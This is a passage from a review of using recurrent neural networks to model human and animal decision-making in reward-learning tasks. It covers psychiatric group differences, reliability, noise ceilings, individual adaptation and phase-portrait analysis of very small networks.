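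Then they applied it to the 101 people, treating each of the 12 blocks as a separate sequence. Points from the same person lay closer together than points from different people, so the map had captured individual differences. Here z₂ mostly controlled whether someone repeated or switched, and z₁ mostly controlled how they reacted to a reward, though only weakly. These roles differ from those in the simulation because the training does not fix which number captures which habit. People with bipolar disorder had clearly lower z₂ than healthy people, and people with depression had somewhat lower z₂. When the researchers ran a GRU with a low z₂ on the game, it alternated between the buttons.

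The groups differed in how often they switched but not in z₁. A psychiatrist who thinks of depression as a loss of interest in rewards might have expected patients to differ in their reaction to rewards instead. The result is only weak evidence against that view, because it comes from one game with small snacks as prizes and z₁ had little effect on choices.

The map also helps explain why the diagnoses were disappointing, since the groups overlapped a great deal. Some bipolar patients had a high z₂ and played more like the average healthy or depressed person than like the average bipolar patient. A network fitted to the whole bipolar group would not show that these patients played differently.

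In the real data, z₂ did not purely measure switching, because a reward also had a bigger effect on the next choice when z₂ was low. The NeurIPS (2019) reviewers all recommended accepting the paper, but one complained that it did not remove parts of the system one at a time to show how much each contributed. That makes it hard to know, for example, whether generating the GRU's weights from the two numbers is better than giving the numbers to a shared GRU as extra inputs.

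In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, Higashi (2026) tested whether a person's position carries over to a different game, using data from 81 people who had each played a two-step and a three-step decision game. The encoder took a new person's choices in one game, and the decoder generated a network to predict that person's choices in the other. This predicted choices better than fitting a Q-learning model to the person in the first game and using the same parameters in the second. When the generated networks played the games themselves, their total winnings correlated with those of the people they imitated (0.67 for transfer in one direction and 0.59 in the other).

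Part of that advantage must come from the network's flexibility, because even a single network for everyone predicted choices within each game better than a Q-learning model with average parameters. Higashi also used one person's network to predict another person's choices, and the predictions got worse as the distance between the two people's positions grew. This is better evidence that the positions describe individuals. The study was not about patients, and the two games were similar, so we don't yet know whether a position measured in a game predicts behaviour outside it.

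### Parameters that change during a session

Both the group networks and the map give each person or group a fixed description, but people may change how they play from minute to minute. This could matter especially in bipolar disorder, where instability is part of the illness. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, trained a network to re-estimate Q-learning parameters on every trial.

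This network was trained on 2,000 simulated Q-learners whose parameters the researchers had set, so it is neither a fitted network nor a task-trained one. On each trial, a learner's parameters had a small chance of jumping to new values. The network saw only choices and rewards, and learned to output both the current parameters and the next choice. The researchers then froze its weights and ran it on human data. Training on simulations gets around the shortage of human data, since the researchers could simulate as many learners as they liked.

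On 30 new simulated learners, the network estimated β more accurately than either ordinary fitting, which assumes fixed parameters, or a Bayesian method that lets them drift slowly. Its estimates of the learning rate were not significantly better. It also worked on learners whose parameters jumped, drifted or stayed the same.

For the Sydney players, the researchers included perseveration (κ) in the simulated learners. The estimates of κ averaged 0.35 (SD 0.14) in the healthy group and 0.15 (SD 0.30) in the bipolar group. In this version of the model, κ is in the same units as the values, so a κ of 0.35 influences the next choice as much as a value difference of 0.35. The researchers picked out one patient with bipolar disorder and one with depression who clearly moved between sticking with one button and switching buttons on every press. In both patients, the estimate of κ changed with the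 behavior, which a model with fixed parameters did not capture.

These two patients help with the earlier puzzle about alternation, because they show that at least some people switch in bursts rather than throughout the game. The group result is harder to interpret because the spread seems to combine differences between people with changes within each person, so a group of steady but very different people could also produce a large standard deviation. Also, the simulated learners' κ never went above 0.5, so the healthy group, which averaged 0.35, had less room to vary upwards.

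A deeper problem is that the network could describe people only as Q-learners, and these people did not behave like Q-learners. If a patient always made each run as long as the last, the network would report a low κ during single presses and a high κ during long runs. The patient would look volatile despite following the same rule throughout. The network was also not trained on any learner for whom rewards encourage switching, so it might register a switch after a reward as a brief drop in perseveration. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues accept that their method is only as good as the model behind the simulations, and suggest training on several kinds of learner, including ones that switch between models.

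The prediction scores support this worry. The network predicted patients' choices better than Q-learning with fixed parameters did, but it had no clear advantage for healthy people. A network fitted directly to the players' choices did better still, so letting the parameters change recovered only some of what Q-learning had missed in the patients.

The researchers also applied their method to 44 people who had played another two-armed bandit. The estimates suggested, plausibly, that choices became more random during blocks in which the two options gave almost the same reward, and less random when one was clearly better. The researchers also found 32 occasions on which someone abandoned an option that had been giving good rewards, and the estimate of β dropped sharply afterwards, from 2.1 to 1.4. This drop is weak evidence that the person changed. Someone with a constant β will sometimes make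 an unlikely choice by chance, and any method that updates its estimate on every trial will then lower its estimate of β. Researchers who select those moments will therefore find a drop whether or not the person changed.

### Predicting symptoms

In *Recurrent neural network and cognitive models extract different information from task behavior*, Chen, Zorowitz and colleagues (2024) trained an LSTM to predict symptoms of compulsivity, as scored by a questionnaire, directly from people's choices, without first modeling the choices themselves. The data came from 975 people who each played 200 trials of the two-stage task.

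The LSTM predicted the scores better than Q-learning-style parameters did, including the measure of model-based learning that Gillan and colleagues had linked to compulsive symptoms. Combining the LSTM with those parameters gave the best predictions. The parameters come from the same choices the LSTM was given, so in principle it could have learned to compute them itself. But it had only 975 people's symptom scores to learn from, and a good theory can supply what a network would need far more data to discover.

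How the researchers summarised the session also mattered. A standard LSTM makes its prediction from the hidden state after the last trial. Chen and colleagues did better by averaging the hidden states across all trials, with more weight on the early ones. They suggest that the final state had lost information about the beginning of the game. Another possibility is that people differ most while they are still learning how the game works.

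Clinical applications of fitted networks from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Recent work on depression has continued to use models whose structure the researchers specify. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes choices in a reward task with a learning model in which people switch between engagement and lapses. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) uses choices and response times from two tasks to look for common factors behind the behaviour of depressed patients and controls. Such models can include explanations that clinicians already consider plausible, such as lapses of attention, and can be fitted with fewer patients than a flexible network needs. Ji-An and colleagues argue that their very small networks could be useful in psychiatry with a few hundred trials per person, but their human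 datasets did not test this clinically.

### Would a person get the same result next week?

A clinician who wants to track a patient through treatment needs a measure that stays the same when the patient hasn't changed. Learning games make this difficult because people also learn how to play them. *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry* points out that players may become more habitual with practice, so the same game might measure something different the second time. It is also unclear which parameters should stay stable, like a personality trait, and which should change with mood.

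The evidence on the reliability of ordinary model parameters is mixed. Mkrtchian and colleagues found good reliability over two weeks for learning rates. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, players learned when to press and when to hold back. Their estimated sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first day and three days later, then levelled off. This suggests that a practice session might help, but reliability in that experiment was low.

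Researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if differences between people persist from one session to the next and close to 0 if they don't. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* reports intraclass correlations of 0.28 and 0.18 for performance on two versions of a reward-learning task, in 49 people who played twice. The correlations for the parameters of the model fitted to their choices ranged from about 0 to 0.48.

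Low reliability weakens the correlation a study can observe between a measure and symptoms. Under the standard formula, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.5 with depression. If the game measures that trait with a reliability of 0.28 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation is only 0.25, which a small study could easily miss.

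Even a parameter that reliably measures how someone plays one game can reveal little about their mental health. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* found that most parameters were easy to recover from simulated data and had fair to good reliability over time. But parameters meant to measure the same thing in different games showed little relation to each other, and there was little evidence that the parameters were related to anxiety or depression.

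Even basic retest evidence is scarce for fitted networks. *Disentangled behavioral representations* reports similarity between blocks, but the blocks spanned only about ten minutes, with 12-second breaks, so fatigue, boredom or a passing mood could explain some of it. Katahira, and Ger, Shahar and Shahar in another study, tested networks on sessions a week or more apart, but they measured how well the networks predicted choices, and a network can predict well because most people play alike. To test reliability, researchers would need to freeze an encoder, run it on the same patients' choices from two different days, and check whether each patient's two positions were closer to each other than to those of other patients with the same diagnosis.

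## What does a network's better prediction prove?

A network's better predictions don't prove that a theory of choice is missing something, though researchers often treat them as proof. If the network does no better, researchers may conclude that the theory has captured everything except noise, but that conclusion is even less safe. Dezfouli and colleagues proposed using networks as a benchmark in this way, to help modellers decide when to stop adding mechanisms.

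Suppose a player's true rule gives one option a probability of 0.8 on every trial and the other 0.2. Even a model that used this exact rule would have an average loss of 0.50 per trial, because the player sometimes makes the unlikely choice. This limit is called the noise ceiling (a ceiling on accuracy, so a floor on the loss). Now suppose a theory has a loss of 0.60 on new choices and a network has a loss of 0.52. The researcher doesn't know the limit, but the network's result shows that the theory's loss could be reduced by at least 0.08.

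If the network had also scored 0.60, the researcher would have no sign that the theory was still 0.10 short of the limit. A network's score shows only that choices are at least that predictable. With less training data, for example, Eckstein and colleagues would have underestimated the limit for their large bandit dataset.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet defend this use of models trained on behaviour, but only for experiments like those in the training data. They argue that estimating the ceiling for each choice shows where a theory falls furthest short, and so where theorists can improve it most, but they don't claim that such a model explains anything.

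### Working out who is playing

A network may predict choices better than a theory because it captures something about how people learn, or because it adjusts to the kind of person who is playing. Katahira argues that we can't distinguish these explanations with the usual comparison, which gives Q-learning one learning rate and one β for everybody. The network also has one set of weights for everybody, but its hidden state can store evidence about the player from their earlier choices.

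Suppose half the players learn at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.9, all with β = 3 and starting values of zero. After pressing A once and winning, a slow learner switches to B 43% of the time and a fast learner 6% of the time. A player who switches therefore has about a 13% chance of being a fast learner, down from 50%. Training pushes a network to track such evidence because doing so lowers its loss. Q-learning with shared parameters can't use it because its learning rate stays the same whatever the player does.

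Katahira simulated 100 players with these learning rates, using the variant of Q-learning in which the value of an unchosen option fades. Each played two sessions of 200 trials, one for fitting the models and one for testing them. He measured error with KL divergence, the average extra surprise from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If the true probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0.65 gives a divergence of about 0.05, and 0.74 gives about 0.01.

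The shared-parameter model had the right rule, but its single learning rate was too fast for half the players and too slow for the other half. Its divergence was about 0.05. The network, a GRU, predicted poorly for about the first 20 trials and then followed both kinds of player closely, with a divergence below 0.01. A researcher who relied on this comparison would have rejected the true model and looked for a mechanism that didn't exist.

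The gap between learning rates in this simulation was extreme. When Katahira varied the gap, adaptation began to improve the network's predictions once the two rates were about 0.4 apart, for example 0.3 and 0.7. The network could also adapt to differences in β.

### Fitting the theory to each person

The obvious remedy is to give the theory separate parameters for each person. With this change in the simulation above, the true model predicted at least as well as the network, while standard Q-learning, which lacks the fading, still did worse.

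The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation. Katahira gave each simulated player separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes and let all the parameters vary continuously across players. The true model, fitted to each player, predicted better than the network, which had adapted only partly to individual players. But standard Q-learning fitted to each player did about as well as the network, because having individual parameters roughly made up for wrongly having a single learning rate. A researcher using the network as a benchmark might have accepted standard Q-learning and never tried the right model.

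The meaning of a comparison therefore depends on how the researcher fitted the theory:

| Theory fitted to | Compared with the network | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | Predicts worse | The theory may lack a mechanism |
| Each person | Predicts as well or better | Little, since individual parameters can make up for a wrong rule |
| Everyone at once | Predicts worse | Little, since the network may be adapting to individuals |
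| Everyone at once | Predicts equally well | There may be little left to gain, if the network has learned the players' rule |

Katahira treats the first row as evidence of a missing mechanism, but another of his simulations shows an exception. When all the players had identical parameters, the true model predicted choices less accurately when fitted to each player separately than when fitted to all players together, because each player's choices gave only rough estimates of the parameters. The network did as well as the jointly fitted model, so it also beat the true model fitted individually. Researchers should therefore fit the theory both ways before deciding that it lacks a mechanism.

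### Testing whether a network adapts

Katahira also proposes a direct check. He feeds the trained network 50 trials from simulated players with a wide range of parameters, then lets it make its own choices. He fits a learning model to those choices. If the estimated parameters cluster around one value whatever history the network received, the network is not carrying information about who was playing.

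In the simulation with two kinds of player, the estimated learning rates clustered around 0.5 after 200 training steps, and the network's predictions matched those of the shared-parameter model. After 1,000 steps, the estimates clustered around 0.1 and 0.9. So the network first learned to imitate an average player and later learned to tell the two kinds apart.

Stopping training at that point would provide a network that doesn't adapt to compare with the theory, but it can also erase real features of how everyone learns, as in the earlier example of unequal learning rates. Shrinking the network doesn't solve the problem either, since two or three units were enough for it to adapt. A network without nonlinear units was less likely to adapt, but it couldn't reproduce standard Q-learning, so it would make a poor benchmark.

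The check takes several hours per network on a laptop, depends on which learning model the researcher fits to the network's choices, and works only if the network keeps behaving like the same player throughout the simulation.

### The same result in three human datasets

Katahira applied all this to three sets of human bandit data. The first came from 143 people in his earlier study with Sugawara. Basic Q-learning and the version with two learning rates both predicted worse than the network, whether he fitted them to each person separately or to everyone together, so they almost certainly lacked something. Models with perseveration or fading values predicted at least as well as the network when fitted to each person, but worse when fitted to everyone. The check showed little sign of adaptation, perhaps because people made only 24 choices for each pair of options. He therefore suspects that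 even these better models lacked some mechanism.

In the third dataset, from 40 people who played sessions of 160 trials, the network again beat every model with shared parameters. But here the check suggested that the network had adapted slightly, so its better predictions were weaker evidence that the models were incomplete. The best of these models, which combined perseveration with fading values, may have been good enough.

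In the second dataset, three of the models did not do significantly worse than the network, even with shared parameters. They might have been adequate, but with only 20 people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The problem also affects larger studies. Eckstein and colleagues' network predicted 68.3% of new people's choices, while their best classical model, which used one set of parameters for everybody, predicted 60.6%. They accept that differences between people may explain some of the network's advantage, but they report further analyses in which such differences did not account for their main results.

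Adaptation could also make the two-number map of the Sydney patients, described earlier, less informative. Katahira points out that the GRU might pick up some of a person's distinguishing characteristics from their earlier choices, leaving less for the two numbers to describe.

It is not always clear what should count as adapting to an individual. Suppose some players prefer the left button from the start and others the right. A classical model with no built-in preference will predict their choices better if it has a perseveration term, because the term picks up each player's favourite after a few presses. A researcher might conclude that people tend to repeat themselves, when the term has captured a stable difference between players. People can also change their learning rate during a session, and a network that tracks such a change captures something real about the person.

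### When the network does no better

Ger and colleagues used a network to test whether some people are harder to predict because their choices are more random. They analysed the choices of 54 young people who had played the two-stage task three times. The standard mixture of model-based and model-free learning predicted choices less well for people with lower IQ. Either these people made noisier choices, or they followed a strategy that the model didn't include.

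In the second case, a flexible network should have improved the predictions most for people with lower IQ, but it improved them by about the same amount at all levels of IQ. Training also had to stop sooner for people with lower IQ, which in the team's simulations was a sign of noisier choices. The team provisionally concluded that people with lower IQ mostly chose more randomly.

This is a better argument than treating whatever the network can't predict as noise. The network doesn't have to reach the ceiling for anyone, as long as it falls short by a similar amount for everyone. But that is still an assumption, and one of the journal's reviewers explained how it could fail. Someone might follow a precise rule that depends on events far in the past, which is hard for recurrent networks to learn. An extreme case would be a player who chose buttons according to the digits of pi. Those choices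 wouldn't be random, but a GRU trained on a few hundred of them would predict barely better than chance.

Stopping early doesn't solve this problem, because a network that can't learn someone's rule will also soon stop improving. The reviewer added that a low learning rate, rather than noise, might cause an early stop. Ger and colleagues responded with simulations in which noise was the main influence, which the reviewer considered a partial answer.

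The other reviewer doubted that the method had proved useful on real people. The main finding was that there was no difference, and with 54 people the study could have missed a moderate one. Two of the three rules in the simulations were also very unlike human play, so simple plots of the choices would have revealed the mismatch and suggested what to change. The network's better predictions implied that the standard model was missing something for every participant, but nobody had investigated what it was.

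Ger and colleagues agreed that a network can't replace careful modelling, but replied that researchers can't tell from plots how well a model should predict, since even the correct model will predict a very noisy player poorly. That is fair, but it applies only where the network has enough data. They had trained theirs on more than 500 other people before fitting it to the 54, and few clinical studies could match that number. In their final assessment, the editors called the technique "valuable" and the evidence from simulations "solid".

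### Is random exploration random?

Luo and colleagues also compared long games with short ones instead of trying to measure the ceiling directly. In their Horizon Task, the experiment dictates the first four choices in each game so that players have comparable information before their first free choice. If that choice looks more random in long games only because the standard model misses some strategy, a flexible network should improve predictions more in long games than in short ones.

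The networks improved accuracy by about the same small amount in both cases, but their probabilities were much better than the standard model's. Compared with a model that always predicted the same probability, the standard model reduced the loss by 22% and the networks by 31% to 39%. Most of this improvement doesn't show up in accuracy, because the standard model often favoured the right option but misjudged how likely the player was to choose it.

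Some of the follow-up tests were weaker than they look. To see whether the gap arose because people changed strategy over many games, Luo and colleagues analysed only each person's first game, and the gap remained. But the networks were right 83% of the time in short games and 75% in long ones, against 88% and 77% for the standard model. With so few games to train on, the networks predicted worse than the simple model they were supposed to improve on, so their results couldn't rule out a hidden pattern.

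In another test, the networks could carry their hidden state over from one game to the next. They learned to give the earlier state little weight, between 0.02 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between long and short games remained. However, the networks received only the four dictated choices and their rewards from each earlier game, not the player's free choices. They therefore had no direct way to detect a pattern across games, such as a tendency to explore the left machine in one game and the right machine in the next.

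Choices also became more predictable towards the end of long games, as expected if people explore less when they have fewer chances left to use what they learn. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the one free choice in a short game, but in this test the network continued from its own predicted choices instead of the player's real ones, which would have made later choices harder to predict.

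A more direct way to estimate the ceiling is to put people in the same situation twice. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues repeated identical games within the Horizon Task. Some of the variability was consistent across repeats, so a model could in principle capture its cause, but much of it was inconsistent. This method doesn't depend on how flexible a network is, but the player may have changed between repeats, through boredom or experience with other games.

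The paper's title, *Random Exploration is Random*, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap doesn't establish true randomness. The data didn't include where players were looking, their small movements or their lapses of attention, all of which might help predict a choice. A noise ceiling always depends on what the researcher measured, so someone with an eye tracker might find a higher one for the same choices.

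### Better predictions with less accurate answers

Researchers also use fitted networks to study what information people rely on when they choose. They remove or replace part of the network's input, such as past rewards, and measure how much worse its predictions become. Xie tested whether the better predictor also gives the more accurate answer about what players rely on. The test used the simulated bandit players described earlier, which nearly always picked the option with the highest learned value.

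Xie first trained networks that never saw any rewards. The fine-tuned language model had a loss of 0.48 without rewards and 0.39 with them, compared with 1.39 for random guessing among the four options. Rewards were the only thing that guided these players' choices, but a researcher might conclude from the small difference in loss that rewards mattered little.

For the second test, Xie used the reward swap described earlier and compared the change in each model's probabilities with the change in the true rule's. Suppose there are two options, and the swap lowers the true probability of choosing A from 0.9 to 0.3, while a network's prediction falls only from 0.85 to 0.70. The true change is −0.60 and the network's is −0.15, so the response error is 0.45. The error would be zero if the two changes were equal.

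| Model | Loss on ordinary choices | Response error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| GRU | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Q-learning with shared parameters | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Q-learning made the worst predictions but reacted most like the true rule. It updated values the same way the players did, but it wrongly gave everybody the same learning rate and turned values into choices with a softmax, which these players didn't use. Under the benchmark argument, the networks' better scores would have correctly shown that something was wrong with the model, but a researcher could easily have blamed the value update, which was the one part that was right.

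A simple model doesn't always react more accurately, though. In Xie's second task, simulated players searched a grid of 25 squares in which neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. The players used each reward to estimate the rewards of nearby squares too, which basic Q-learning can't do. When their choices depended only on rewards, again apart from some random choices, the language model beat Q-learning on both ordinary predictions (1.95 against 2.18) and response error (0.37 against 0.49). The transformer hardly reacted to the swap. Its loss rose by 0.015, compared with 1.50 for the true rule.

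Xie recommends trying any such test on simulated players before drawing conclusions about people from it. If a network underestimates the role of rewards in simulated players whose rule is known, a small effect in human data is no reason to think that people ignored rewards. An accurate result on simulated players would be weaker evidence that the test works on people, because people may not follow any of the simulated rules.

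## How can the hidden state of a very small network be read?

A network's better predictions can suggest that a model is missing a mechanism, but not which one. To find it, Ji-An and colleagues use a network so small that its whole memory is one or two numbers. They can then plot how each choice and reward changes those numbers, and compare the result with the same plot for Q-learning or any other model.

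Studying the weights directly would help less, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Neuroscientists had already met this problem in networks trained on tasks. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the usual way around it to Sussillo and Barak. They searched for a network's fixed points, the hidden states that a given input leaves unchanged, and worked out whether nearby states move towards or away from each one. Networks trained on the same task can have the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights are very different.

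### How small can the network be?

Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to eight datasets from six tasks, three played by animals and three by people. In the animals' versions of the two-stage task, the animals choose only at the first stage.

| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 82,509 in total | 1 to 2 |
| Two-stage task | 4 rats, 10 mice | 167,931 in total | 1 to 2 |
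| Two-stage task in which the odds of reaching each state also reverse | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 1 to 4 |
| Three-armed reversal learning | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5 to 20 |
| Four-armed drifting bandit | 918 people | 150 each | 5 to 20 |
| Original two-stage task | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5 to 20 |

In every animal dataset, the best network predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models. The networks also predicted better than classical models of the same size. For example, a network with two units did better than every classical model that keeps two variables. For the mice in the third task, a network with four units did better than the most elaborate classical model, which keeps 13 variables, including separate values for particular movements.

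The human sessions were short, so the team used the distillation method described earlier to get a network for each person. Networks with 50 units did about as well as those with 5 to 20. Even networks with 2 to 4 units beat all the classical models of the same size.

Small networks predict animals' choices better than classical models, though the paper behind UC San Diego's press release *How Do We Reach Decisions?* calls some of the improvements numerically modest. The release describes the improvement as large and attributes it to classical models assuming optimal behaviour. But many of the models the networks outperformed don't assume optimal behaviour, since they include forgetting, side biases or perseveration. The networks must therefore have picked up departures from optimal play that those models leave out.

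Having to work out who is playing complicated the comparisons in the previous section. This is less of a concern with the animals, because each network learned from a single animal and had no other individuals to tell apart.

### How much of the past matters

Ji-An and colleagues use the number of units to estimate the dimensionality of behaviour, which is the smallest number of summaries of the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible. A Q-learner with separate values for two options has a dimensionality of two, or three if it also keeps a running record of past choices. If it keeps only the two values and they are always exact opposites, its dimensionality is one.

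The team estimated an animal's dimensionality as the network size that predicted its choices significantly better than every smaller size and that no larger size improved on. For most animals in the first two tasks, the estimate was one or two, so they seem to carry very little forward from one trial to the next, at least in these tasks.

The tasks partly explain this, because an animal choosing between two options doesn't need to remember much. The human tasks had more options and, in one case, payouts anywhere from 0 to 100. A person playing the original two-stage task has to keep three preferences up to date, one for the first choice and one for the choice in each of the two states. One or two units were therefore unlikely to be enough for the human tasks.

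The estimates can be too low or too high. A network may miss a variable that changes very slowly, such as how thirsty a mouse is, or one that would take more data to detect. It may also need extra units to reproduce a complicated relationship between only a few variables. The human estimates are even less direct because each person's network learned to match a teacher network with 20 units, so they partly describe how the teacher summarised the past.

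### Drawing a phase portrait

It is easiest to see how the plots work with a model whose rule is known. Take the Q-learner from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3, but let the value of the unchosen option fade by 30% on every trial. If the player chooses A and wins, the value of A becomes 0.7 × Q(A) + 0.3 and the value of B becomes 0.7 × Q(B). The logit L is 3 × (Q(A) − Q(B)), so

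new L = 0.7 × L + 0.9

change in L = 0.9 − 0.3 × L

Plotting the change in L against L gives a straight line that slopes downwards and crosses zero at L = 3, where the player chooses A about 95% of the time. This is a fixed point, because another reward for A no longer changes the preference. If the player starts out indifferent, successive rewards for A move L from 0 to 0.90, then 1.53, then 1.97, closing 30% of the remaining distance to 3 each time. The fixed point is therefore stable, meaning that if L is slightly above or below 3, further rewards for A move it back towards 3.

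After an unrewarded choice of either option, the change is −0.3 × L, which moves the player towards indifference. After a rewarded choice of B, the change is −0.9 − 0.3 × L, so the fixed point is at L = −3. A phase portrait plots all these lines together. The table gives three points from each line.

| Event | Change at L = −3 (prefers B) | Change at L = 0 (indifferent) | Change at L = 3 (prefers A) |
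|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, no reward | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| B, reward | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| B, no reward | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

One entry may look odd, because a player who strongly prefers B, tries A and gets nothing becomes *more* likely to choose A next time. This happens because the value of B fades when the player chooses A, and since it started higher, it drops by more than the value of A does.

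The portrait also shows the learning rate. Ji-An and colleagues define the effective learning rate as the change in L divided by the distance from L to the fixed point. For a reward from A, that is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 at L = 0 and 1.8 / 6 = 0.3 at L = −3. If a network's line had the same fixed point and the same change at L = 0, but a change of 3.0 at L = −3, its effective learning rate at L = −3 would be 3.0 / 6 = 0.5. So a curved line means that the player's learning rate depends on their current preference, unlike that of a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate.

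A Bayesian player has a very different portrait. This player is built with the rules of the game: one option is better, the two occasionally swap, and each gives a reward at a known rate. In the monkeys' game, the better option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Getting nothing from A is then exactly as strong evidence that B is better as getting a reward from B, so the lines for these two events coincide. After repeated failures at A, the Bayesian player comes to prefer B, whereas the Q-learner only becomes indifferent.

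The two players also respond differently to surprises. A reward affects the Q-learner most when it comes from the less preferred option. A Bayesian player who is 98% sure that B is better will treat a reward from A as probably luck. If we ignore the small chance of a swap, that player's probability that A is better rises only from 2% to about 4.5%. For a Bayesian player who began at 50%, it would rise to 70%.

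### What a monkey's portrait showed

Ji-An and colleagues' phase portrait of a one-unit network fitted to one monkey looked more like Q-learning than Bayesian inference. Unrewarded choices moved the network towards indifference, surprising rewards had large effects, and a failure at one option did not count as a success for the other. Comparing prediction scores could also have favoured Q-learning, but it would not have shown which features of the monkey's behaviour were responsible.

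The portrait also had three features that none of the classical models shared:

- The lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference.
- The lines for unrewarded A and unrewarded B separated only when the monkey strongly preferred one option. In the Q-learner above they are the same line, and ordinary perseveration would separate them at every level of preference. The monkey's tendency to repeat itself therefore seemed to depend on how strong its preference already was.
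- The fixed points for rewards from A and from B were not equally far from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Ji-An and colleagues describe this as greater sensitivity to rewards from one of the options.

Some of these features appeared in several animals and others in only one.

There is reason to be careful with the details, because the unusual perseveration appeared at the far end of A's lines, which depends on few choices. At L = −3, a player chooses A on only about 5% of trials. The two monkeys made 15,500 choices in total, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

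The other reason is that two-unit networks predicted the monkeys' choices best. If a monkey kept separate values for A and B, the effect of a reward from A would depend on A's value, not just on the difference between the two values. A network that had to represent both values with one number might produce a curved line even if the monkey's learning rate never changed.

### Rewards after a rare transition

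A phase portrait becomes crowded when a task has many possible events. The reversal task has four (two options, each with or without a reward), but the animals' two-stage task has eight, because each choice can lead to either of two states. Ji-An and colleagues therefore reduce each event's line to one number, the preference setpoint, which is the event's fixed point divided by the largest fixed point. A setpoint of 1 means that repeating the event would eventually produce the strongest preference for A, −1 means the same for B, and 0 means indifference.

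For the two players described above, the setpoints in the reversal task are:

| Event | Q-learning with fading | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 1 | 1 |
| A, no reward | 0 | −1 |
| B, reward | −1 | −1 |
| B, no reward | 0 | 1 |

In the two-stage task, the network fitted to the rats had a setpoint close to 0 for rewards that followed a rare transition, which means these rewards moved the rats towards having no preference. This was unexpected because neither a model-free nor a model-based learner should respond this way. Suppose A usually leads to the blue state and B to the orange state, but this time A leads to orange and is rewarded. A model-free learner should move towards A, and a model-based learner towards B.

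Ji-An and colleagues call this reward-induced indifference and found it in several rats and mice. It was weaker in the version of the task where the odds of reaching each state could reverse. Animals that showed a stronger effect tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62), although this doesn't show that the indifference helped them.

The team reports that none of the classical models showed the effect, but one of them can produce it in principle. In a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, the model-free part pulls towards A and the model-based part towards B. With odds of 80% and 20%, the team's equations imply that the two pulls cancel exactly when the model-based part has a weight of 0.625. The mixtures that best fitted the animals presumably had other weights. Still, an animal could be indifferent after a rare transition because it combined these two familiar strategies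 in the right proportion, without using a new kind of strategy.

### Adding a second unit

With two units, the logit no longer describes the whole hidden state, because two different pairs of values can give the same preference now but change differently after the next reward. Ji-An and colleagues therefore plot a vector field, with one unit on each axis and an arrow from each point to where the state will be after a given event.

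They also restricted each unit in these networks to contribute to the score of only one option, so the axes correspond to A and B, as they do in Q-learning. Without this restriction, each unit might represent a mixture of the two preferences.

A standard Q-learner doesn't change the value of the unchosen option, so all its arrows for a choice of A are parallel to the A axis. If choosing A keeps being rewarded, the value of A approaches the size of the reward while the value of B stays the same. The resting points therefore form a line, called a line attractor. The network fitted to the monkey had these too. Some related evidence comes from the brain. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck) compared recurrent networks with neural activity in a similar task. The journal's assessment was that the activity was partly consistent with a line attractor,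 but that the evidence was incomplete because of problems with the training and analysis of the networks.

The monkey's network differed from the Q-learner in two ways. After a reward, the arrows were slightly tilted because the unchosen option's value decayed a little. After an unrewarded choice, the chosen option's value moved towards the other option's value, not towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues call this pattern "drift-to-the-other".

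Suppose A has a value of 0.3 and B a value of 0.9, and the monkey chooses A and gets nothing. In standard Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3, the value of A falls to 0.21. With drift-to-the-other at the same rate, it rises to 0.3 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.48.

A one-unit network could not have revealed this. In the example, the difference between the values shrinks by 30%, from 0.6 to 0.42. It would also have shrunk to 0.42 if both values had instead faded towards zero by 30%. The two rules have the same effect on the current preference, but the first leaves the values at 0.48 and 0.90 and the second leaves them at 0.21 and 0.63. This distinction only shows in how the monkey responds to later rewards, so the network needs a second number to represent it.

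### More than two units

Nobody can draw a useful vector field for a network with five units. For larger networks, Ji-An and colleagues use a method they call dynamical regression. They run the network, record its preferences before and after each kind of event, and fit an equation that predicts the change. With two options, the equation for the change in the preference for A is

change in P(A) = b₀ + b₁ × P(A) + b₂ × P(B)

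where P(A) and P(B) are here the network's scores for the two options before the softmax, not probabilities. A standard Q-learner with a rate of 0.3 has b₁ = −0.3 and b₂ = 0 after an unrewarded choice of A. With drift-to-the-other, b₂ is 0.3, because a high score for B now pulls A upwards. The monkey's two-unit network did have a positive b₂, which agreed with its vector field.

The team then fitted these equations to the networks for individual people. In the three-armed reversal task, each outcome changed the preferences for all three options, but affected the chosen option differently from the unchosen ones. In the four-armed bandit, a reward from one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. In the original two-stage task, the preference for a rewarded option moved towards a level that depended on whether the transition had been common or rare.

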